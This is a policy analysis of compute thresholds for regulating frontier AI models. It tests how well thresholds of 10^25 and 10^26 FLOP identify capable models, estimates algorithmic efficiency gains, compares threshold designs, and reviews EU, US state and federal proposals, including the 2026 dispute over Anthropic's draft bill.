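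### Scoring a threshold as a classifier

A compute threshold sorts models into two groups, much as a medical test sorts patients. An analyst can score it by choosing a level of capability that should trigger scrutiny and counting four outcomes:

| | Capable | Not capable |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Hit | False alarm |
| Below the threshold | Miss | Correctly left out |

Two figures summarise the result:

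sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)

specificity = correctly left out / (correctly left out + false alarms)

Sensitivity is the share of capable models that the threshold catches, and specificity is the share of less capable ones that it leaves alone.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes data for a small test, which can use the twelve models that have both an ECI score and a compute estimate. The test excludes three others, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, because Epoch AI inferred their compute from benchmark scores, and including them would make the test circular.

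The last column shows how far each model was behind the best ECI score of any model released by then.

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | ECI | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.3 | 7.2 |
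| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 141.7 | 5.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 0 |
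| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 | 5.3 |

The correlation between the logarithm of compute and the ECI is only 0.38 across all 12 models, but it is 0.72 among the eight released in 2025, so the comparison has to be limited to models released in the same period.

"Capable" can sensibly be defined relative to other models or as a fixed level of ability. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones of their time, so one cut-off is scoring less than five points behind the best model at the time. A regulator worried about a specific danger may care more about a fixed level, such as an ECI above 140, though that cut-off only makes sense here for the 2025 models.

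| Capability cut-off | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correctly left out | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points behind the best | 10^25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 83% | 100% |
| Less than 5 points behind the best | 10^26 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 17% | 100% |
| ECI above 140, 2025 only | 10^25 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 60% | 100% |
| ECI above 140, 2025 only | 10^26 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 20% | 100% |

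The European threshold covers the leading models of each period well, missing only DeepSeek-R1 under the first cut-off. It does less well at covering models above a fixed level of capability, missing Kimi K2 Thinking and the May version of R1, both reasoning models. The American threshold misses most of the capable models under either definition because only Grok 4 of the 12 models is above it.

These results depend on the cut-off. If "capable" means less than 2.5 points behind the best model, the 10^25 threshold sorts all 12 models correctly. With a six-point cut-off, it misses four. The May version of R1 was 5.02 points behind, so with a five-point cut-off, a tiny change in its score would make it a second miss.

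The sample is also very small. With five hits out of six, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 36% to almost 100%. Three of the models below the threshold are versions of the same DeepSeek base model, so they are not independent cases. GPT-5's compute could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and if it was above 10^26, the American threshold would have two hits instead of one. The specificity figures are a poor guide to the industry as a whole, since adding hundreds of weak, small models would push them close to 100% for any high threshold.

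Epoch AI's other estimates add four models above 10^25, which allows a partial check. Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 and Qwen3-Max were less than five points behind the best model at release, so they count as hits. GPT-4.5 was 5.1 points behind, so it counts as a false alarm. With these four included, the 10^25 threshold has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 86%. The link between compute and capability can still be weak for individual models. Grok 3 scored 138.7, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month earlier and used less than a hundredth as much compute.

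Epoch AI classifies five more models as above or below 10^25 FLOP without giving a compute figure for them. Four would be hits, and OpenAI's o4-mini would be a miss. But Epoch AI put the four above the threshold because they were flagship models from leading developers, so they are weak evidence that compute and capability are correlated.

The ECI may not measure how well models do real work. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index that month, so anyone repeating this test with current scores may get slightly different results.

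### Which errors a first filter can tolerate

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only needs to identify models for a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. In the test above, models over the 10^25 threshold generally scored higher than those under it. The exact ranking followed compute less closely, since GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

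*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies this argument to process rules, such as a duty to register a model, which give the government a much better view of the most advanced models at little cost. The paper accepts that regulators would need to carefully weigh the costs and benefits of rules that restrict how a developer may release a model. It argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

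This works well for false alarms, but most of the errors in the test were misses, which a later evaluation cannot correct. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add false alarms, which are less of a problem in a first filter. To include DeepSeek-R1, the threshold would have to fall below 4 × 10^24. All six leading models would then be above it, but so would four of the other six, and specificity would drop from 100% to 33%.

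Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch distilled or biological models, which may use far less compute than even a lower threshold. The Commission's power to designate smaller models could help, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act allows regulators to classify models using benchmarks and other indicators. But the Commission would first have to find the model itself, because the developer has no duty to notify it.

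Testing models that exceed the threshold can also miss capabilities that appear later. A model may pass its tests at release and then become more capable when users give it better tools or much more inference compute. Its training compute stays the same, so the threshold gives the regulator no reason to test it again.

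## Testing whether a threshold keeps its meaning over time

The meaning of a fixed compute threshold changes over time for two reasons. The largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold comes to include models further and further behind the leaders. Developers also find better methods and data, so a new model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP can do more than a model trained with the same compute in 2023. If a regulator chose 10^25 FLOP to identify the leading models or a certain level of ability, the threshold will no longer do so after a few years.

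### Effective compute

Researchers usually express better methods as a saving in compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor a each year, then a model trained with C FLOP, t years after a base year, has:

effective compute = C × a^t

A model's effective compute is the compute that the same capability would have required with the methods of the base year. If a, the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, is 3 and the base year is 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put it above the American threshold of 10^26 by 2023 standards.

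Dividing instead of multiplying gives the compute that a later developer needs to match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP:

| Yearly gain a | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

All four rates come from published estimates. At 3x a year, the matching 2026 model uses more than 10^23 FLOP, the lower European figure, and at 6x it uses less. The last row's figure of 4.6 × 10^19 operations is not credible over three years, since a single Nvidia A100 at its rated speed would finish that many in under two days. A rate measured over a short period may be correct for that period but useless for a longer projection.

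### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3x goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, where the score measures how well a model predicts the next token. Their starting point was a scaling law:

loss = A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

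The estimate assumes that better methods have the same effect as increasing both parameters and tokens by a fixed percentage each year, with the percentages estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives a, the factor by which the compute needed for a given score falls each year. That compute halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

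This estimate covers only pre-training, so it omits the reasoning methods that have improved models so much since 2024. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result badly and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

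*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, uses newer models and a combined capability score. It assumes a straight line:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share their methods and data. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a = e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

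Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from 12 models. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a value for a of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x. Estimating k from all the models together lowers a to between 2.7x and 3.5x. That approach overstates k because later models have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate includes gains that came from better methods. An ordinary regression on both compute and release date gives 20x.

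The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each level on a benchmark index, MIRI identified the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The estimated fall is 16x a year for the median level and 60x for a weighted average. MIRI's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

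One pair of models supports a high figure. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40x a year. But rates estimated from a few models are fragile. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports results for individual levels that range from 2x to 30,000x. At one level, where the line was fitted to three models, dropping a single model could change the rate from 70x to 1.2x, or to about ten million. Similarly, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which would come to 5^12, or 244 million, over a year.

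A commenter on the post blamed the high average on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which he thought had used large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. He withdrew the claim after a rerun without them lowered the average only to 44x and left the median at 16x. His other objections are harder to answer. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and reasoning models get part of their score from inference compute, which the method doesn't count. Even so, he agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up and predicted a fall of about 13x over the following year.

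The estimates differ partly because the catch-up rate includes gains from distillation and training on other models' output, while the main estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out distilled models. The catch-up rate also reflects the advantage a follower gets from knowing that a result is possible. It is the relevant rate for a regulator who wants to know how soon a capability will appear below the threshold, because developers are free to use distillation.

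Epoch AI's newsletter reviews all these estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year for the compute saving, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It suggests that better data accounts for much of the gain, and notes that companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure progress there reliably. The evidence supports a severalfold saving each year, but not a specific figure.

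### Gains that depend on scale

Using a single value of a assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Most later improvements, such as new ways of encoding a word's position, each cut compute by less than a factor of two, and together they seemed to save about the same share at every size.

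Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total saving of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the saving came from the move to transformers and a better division of compute between parameters and data, two changes that help large models most. For very small models, the saving over the same period was under 100x, or at most about 1.5x a year. The extrapolation is a weakness because none of the experiments went much beyond 10^18 FLOP. The result for 2023 depends on the curves staying straight for four more orders of magnitude, and applying it to 10^25 depends on several more.

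If the finding holds, an a measured along the growing frontier overstates how fast capability rises at a fixed threshold. Suppose a new design saves 10x at 10^23 FLOP and 50x at 10^25. Researchers who follow the largest runs as they grow will see the saving rise each year and record it as steady progress, but at a fixed 10^25 FLOP the design brings its gain only once. That a also gives too low an estimate of the compute a new model needs to match an old one trained with 10^25 FLOP, because the design saves less at lower compute.

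An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better methods raise capability only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. Models trained at a fixed compute threshold would then eventually stop improving. Progress in models below a threshold may also depend on work done with compute above it. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

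So far, newer models have been more capable than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models of almost equal compute released at different times. In the four groups closest to 10^25 FLOP, capability rose by between 0.4 and 0.8 units a year, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart. Each group has only five to nine models. The paper's central figure for progress at constant compute is lower, at 0.3 units a year. At that rate, three years of progress would improve models trained at the threshold by most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

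### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones is a more direct measure of how capabilities spread. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so once a model with a dangerous ability is released this way, a regulator can no longer control who uses it. Several leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, are also below the European threshold.

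| What Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and its other pages compare | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability (ECI), earlier estimate | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| General capability (ECI), since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

Epoch AI compares open models' current general gap of 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate of the lag has risen from three months to four, but so small a change is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The true lag may be longer than either estimate. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The outside companies that host open models for the private tests may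 run them badly, which could explain part of that difference.

General progress in methods alone cannot explain such short lags. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, who starts from equally good methods, needs log(10) / log(a) years to catch up. That is 25 months if methods improve 3x a year, 15 months at 6x and 10 months at 16x. Catching up in four months would require a rate of 1,000x a year. Open-weight developers must be learning from the leading models, starting with better methods than the formula assumes, or facing a smaller gap in compute. Companies disclose too little about the closed models for outsiders to tell how much each of these contributes.

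### Constant capability or constant scope

A regulator who wants a threshold to go on marking the same capability has to lower it by a factor a each year. To keep it the same distance from the largest run, and so keep its scope roughly constant, the regulator has to raise it by g, the yearly growth in the largest runs, which Epoch AI puts at about 5x. If T is the original threshold:

constant capability = T / a^t

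constant distance = T × g^t

ratio between them = (a × g)^t

At 3x and 5x, the two targets separate 15-fold a year:

| Year | Constant capability | Constant distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 225 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3,375 |

Better estimates would change how fast the two targets move apart, but the targets would still conflict. The gap between them grows by a factor of a × g each year, which is also the yearly growth in the effective compute of the largest runs. If a is 6, the gap grows 30-fold a year.

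Either choice has awkward results by 2026. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $260,000, which many universities and small companies could afford. A threshold there would cover hundreds of models, most ordinary by then. No model with a published estimate reaches 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Measuring from Grok 4, the largest known run, instead of from the trend gives a lower threshold of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and only Grok 3 and Grok 4 have estimates above it.

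The conflict comes from two reasons for having a threshold. If the concern is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the existence of larger models doesn't reduce the danger, so the right target is constant capability. If the purpose is to examine new abilities, these should appear first in the leading models, so the right target is constant distance. Keeping the number fixed is a compromise that achieves neither. At the rates in the table, a model at a fixed threshold gains the equivalent of three times more compute each year, while its compute relative to the largest run falls by a factor of five.

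### Fitting capability against compute

An analyst can test for drift in capability with one regression for each year's models:

capability = b + k × log10(compute / threshold)

Dividing compute by the threshold makes b the expected capability of a model trained with exactly the threshold amount. If b and k are the same in two successive years, the threshold still marks the same capability. If b rises and k does not, methods have improved equally at every size, and the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of 10^(rise in b / k). If k rises as well, larger models have gained more than smaller ones, and the factor has to be calculated separately for each amount of compute.

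The earlier comparison of ECI scores with training compute used 12 models, of which three came out in 2024 and eight in 2025. Lines fitted separately to each year have similar slopes, rising by 4.7 points per tenfold increase in compute in 2024 and by 4.1 in 2025. With a common slope, the expected score at 10^25 FLOP rises from 128.5 in 2024 to 142.1 in 2025. This increase of 13.6 points has a 95% interval of about 9 to 18 and is more than half of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

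The test therefore detects drift even in this tiny sample, but three models are too few to estimate the slope reliably. The test also does not separate the effects of training from those of inference, because most of the 2025 models reason at length before they answer and none of the 2024 models do.

Converting the rise into a value of a is much less reliable. With the fitted slope of about 4.1 points, the saving would be 2,000-fold in just under a year, which is not believable. The slope is probably too flat because most of the smaller models with both a score and a compute estimate, such as DeepSeek's, are unusually efficient. With the slope of roughly 9 points that the Llama families give on the same scale, the saving falls to about 30-fold. An analyst should therefore report the change in b, which needs no division by an uncertain slope, and give a only as a range.

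More years of data would help, but the rate of drift may also change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The same procedure also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none, so a single break in a trend is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the rate changed.

### Other things that move the series

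Changes in compute estimates can also shift the line, even when the models themselves haven't changed. Early versions of the MIRI analysis gave a rate of about 200x because two small models had wrong compute figures in Epoch AI's database. Methods based on the least compute used at each capability level are especially sensitive to such errors, because an estimate that is too low becomes the minimum, while one that is too high usually drops out. After a database revision, the analyst should also refit the earlier years so that the series doesn't mix old and new estimates.

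Changing the counting rule has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to distill a new model from a parent that took 10^25, and the new model matches the parent. The usual method counts only the new model's training, which gives a tenfold reduction in compute. If the parent's training is included, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and there is no reduction. Epoch AI points out that compute understated in this way appears in the estimates as software progress. The European rules leave out parent models but include private synthetic data, so a series that follows the legal definition can differ from one that counts only the main run.

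Post-training raises the same problem, because most of the compute figures in the MIRI analysis cover only pre-training. If reinforcement learning doubled a model's total training compute, a figure that left it out would be 0.3 orders of magnitude too low. Based on the slope from the Llama families, the model would then appear almost 3 ECI points better than expected for its recorded compute.

The capability score can also drift if developers train for the benchmarks in it. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results leading developers publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equivalent to less than half a year of progress at constant compute, and the difference was not statistically significant. An analyst can repeat the regression on only the less publicised benchmarks and check whether b still rises.

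## Setting and revising a threshold

A regulator setting a compute threshold first has to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to catch a known danger should fall as training methods improve, while one meant to catch new abilities should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. The regulator then has to determine how many models its staff can review, whether missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless one, and who may change the threshold later.

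A legislature that picks a round number can easily overlook how many models the agency has the staff to review. Under the formula that roughly matched Kumar and Manning's forecast, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch about 25 new models in 2027 and 36 in 2028. An agency with staff for 15 reviews a year would fall behind in 2027, even if the true count were a third lower.

Which error is worse depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. A review is worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds:

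break-even chance = cost of a review / (harm × chance that the review prevents it)

Suppose a review costs $2 million and would prevent the harm half the time. If the harm would be $1 billion, the review breaks even when the chance that a model would cause it is 0.4%, or one in 250. An agency that accepts those figures should tolerate many false alarms. The result changes if the law delays the release of every model above the threshold, because a delay can cost a developer far more than $2 million. It also changes once the agency has no spare capacity, since each extra review then displaces another.

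### Five designs

California, New York and Illinois all use a fixed number. A developer can tell from its own budget, months before a run starts, whether the law will apply, without negotiating with an official. Elected legislators also keep control of the rule's scope. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only through a joint resolution of Congress. Legislation is slow, however. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest runs grow more than fivefold in that time.

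A scheduled rise keeps most of that certainty. The law could, for example, raise the threshold fivefold every January. Developers can plan around the schedule, and companies have little to gain from lobbying once it is law. None of the main federal proposals of 2026 does this for compute, although Anthropic's does something similar for its revenue test, which it adjusts for inflation. But legislators have to guess how fast training compute will grow. If a threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and rises 5x a year while the largest run grows only 3.3x, the threshold overtakes the largest run after five and a half years, and the law covers nobody. If the largest run grows 2.3x a year, the rate in the public record since Gemini Ultra, this happens after three years.

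Hooker and Cohere favour thresholds that adjust as models change. One option is a frontier-relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run so far. This requires no forecast of compute growth, and the number of cases each year should stay fairly steady. But the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which the leading developers no longer publish, so the design depends on confidential reporting. A single outlier can also raise the threshold sharply. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a threshold at a tenth of the record would have jumped from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same month and scored within a point of the best model on the ECI, would have been below the new threshold.

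Legislators in the three states, the sponsors of the main House bill and Anthropic all combine compute with revenue or research spending. This spares universities and small companies, and a company's accounts are easier to check than its FLOP count. The objection is that a small company can train a dangerous model. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on its developer's sales, and a company that releases its models' weights for free may never have much revenue.

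The fifth design drops compute as the main trigger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. They point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that their risks also come from the computing power used to run them. A test based on one model's characteristics may soon be out of date, and they doubt that an agency could easily keep updating it. US law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change quickly.

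A developer-based rule would cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would apply however the company divided its compute among pre-training, post-training and inference. Like a revenue test, it would miss small developers, but the gap would be larger because no model could bring a small developer within the rule. It could also cover a big company whose models are all far behind the leading ones.

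Tested capability is the measure closest to what legislators care about. Heim and Koessler would use it for the second stage, after a compute threshold is used to select the models to test. Anthropic (2026) suggests that the law might need a capability threshold later, since dangerous models may take less compute to train over time. Capability is awkward as the first trigger, though, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Developers also have a reason not to look very hard for abilities that would bring them under regulation.

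These weaknesses are a good reason to keep capability tests as the second stage, as long as the agency can also select models below the compute threshold for testing.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission has the clearest revision powers of any authority with a threshold in force. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, it can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, which the Commission writes itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

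Under the article, the thresholds should reflect the state of the art, taking into account developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission could use these criteria to justify raising or lowering the thresholds, but it had not changed them as of the consolidated text of July 2026, two and a half years after the political agreement on 10^25.

Article 52 allows individual cases to be corrected by rebuttal or designation without changing the threshold. A provider must make its rebuttal when it notifies the Commission and base it on the model's specific characteristics. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a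 high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation or accepted a rebuttal so far. It has been able to fine these providers for only a few months, so this is weak evidence of how it will use either procedure.

California's legislature kept the power to revise the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them. It reports to the legislature, which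 does not have to act on its recommendations. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that provision. South Korea instead leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a new act.

The AI Diffusion Framework controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, because guarding a model's weights does little good if anyone can download a better one. As open-weight models improved, the exemption would have covered more closed models without a new decision by regulators.

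This link to open-weight models never had any effect. When the Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework in January 2025, the largest open-weight model with a reliable estimate was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit of 10^26 FLOP applied. The Bureau also never enforced the Framework. Tying a threshold to open-weight models suits export controls better than safety testing, because the release of one dangerous open model does not make a second dangerous model safe. The link would also have let any company loosen American controls by publishing the weights of a large enough model.

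### The American dispute over 10^25

The federal government had no single plan for AI in 2026. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before wider release, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The next day, OpenAI published its own blueprint, which included a proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) describes this proposal as "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft kept the states' compute threshold of 10^26 and added a revenue test for frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's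 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of that draft into a separate bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then sorts developers into tiers by their finances over the preceding 36 months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each tier must do:

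| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

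The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, publish the conclusion, and wait at least 180 days before a change takes effect. The review must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason a threshold might need to be lowered. An Under Secretary who found dangerous models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could say so in the published review, but covering them would require a new act of Congress. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on these subjects, so a state could not cover those models either.

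The AI developer Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026. The framework would cover companies that develop models requiring more compute than this and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and the framework does not limit the review to increases.

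In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers a draft bill. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

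Critics focused on the draft's override of state laws and the narrow conditions for blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also found its rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" compared with those in the FRONTIER Act, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. If that applies to the threshold too, the draft drops the yearly review that makes a low number like 10^25 easier to defend. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

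David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, criticised the number itself. On 17 October he asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier, and wrote that the draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post). He criticised it again on 30 November, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that a 10^25 cut-off was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would.

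EconoTimes does not name the text that contains the figure. The June framework certainly contains it, and the draft bill probably does too, since Sacks said so and Anthropic based the bill on the framework. Amodei's outline instead uses a trigger based on capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the outline's main elements as risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before a powerful model helps to build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), these thresholds would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards.

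Sacks's arithmetic is reasonable. No published estimate of training compute reaches 10^27 operations, but 100,000 Blackwell chips, the number OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, could perform that many in about four months at 40% utilisation.

His point about small firms is weaker, because 10^25 FLOP is only half of Anthropic's test, which also covers revenue and spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the framework's rules would apply only to the largest developers. It attributes the revenue and spending tests to the framework but does not say whether the draft bill includes them, so this reply certainly holds for the framework but only probably for the bill. The next table applies the rival tests to five invented developers, assuming that each developer's finances have stayed the same for three years and that all its revenue comes from AI.

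| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue a year | AI research spending a year | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $150 million | No duties | No duties | Not covered |
| Established AI company | 5 × 10^25 | $700 million | $500 million | No duties | No duties | Covered |
| New developer with one big model | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $400 million | Basic duties | Large | Not covered |
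| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Leading developer | 10^27 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Full duties | Very large | Covered |

The startup has no duties under any of the three, which answers the simplest version of Sacks's objection. But it would already have duties if it sold in Europe, where all five models exceed the 10^25 threshold and there is no size test.

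Sacks has a better argument about the established AI company in the second row. It is not small, but its model is a twentieth the size of the leader's, and only Anthropic's framework covers it. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a September post in which Sacks objected to evaluators who "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". More companies will be in that position each year, because AI revenue is growing and a run of 10^25 FLOP cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices. Any company that meets Anthropic's size tests can afford such a run, so the compute figure will exclude few of them. In practice, the framework comes close to the developer-based rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

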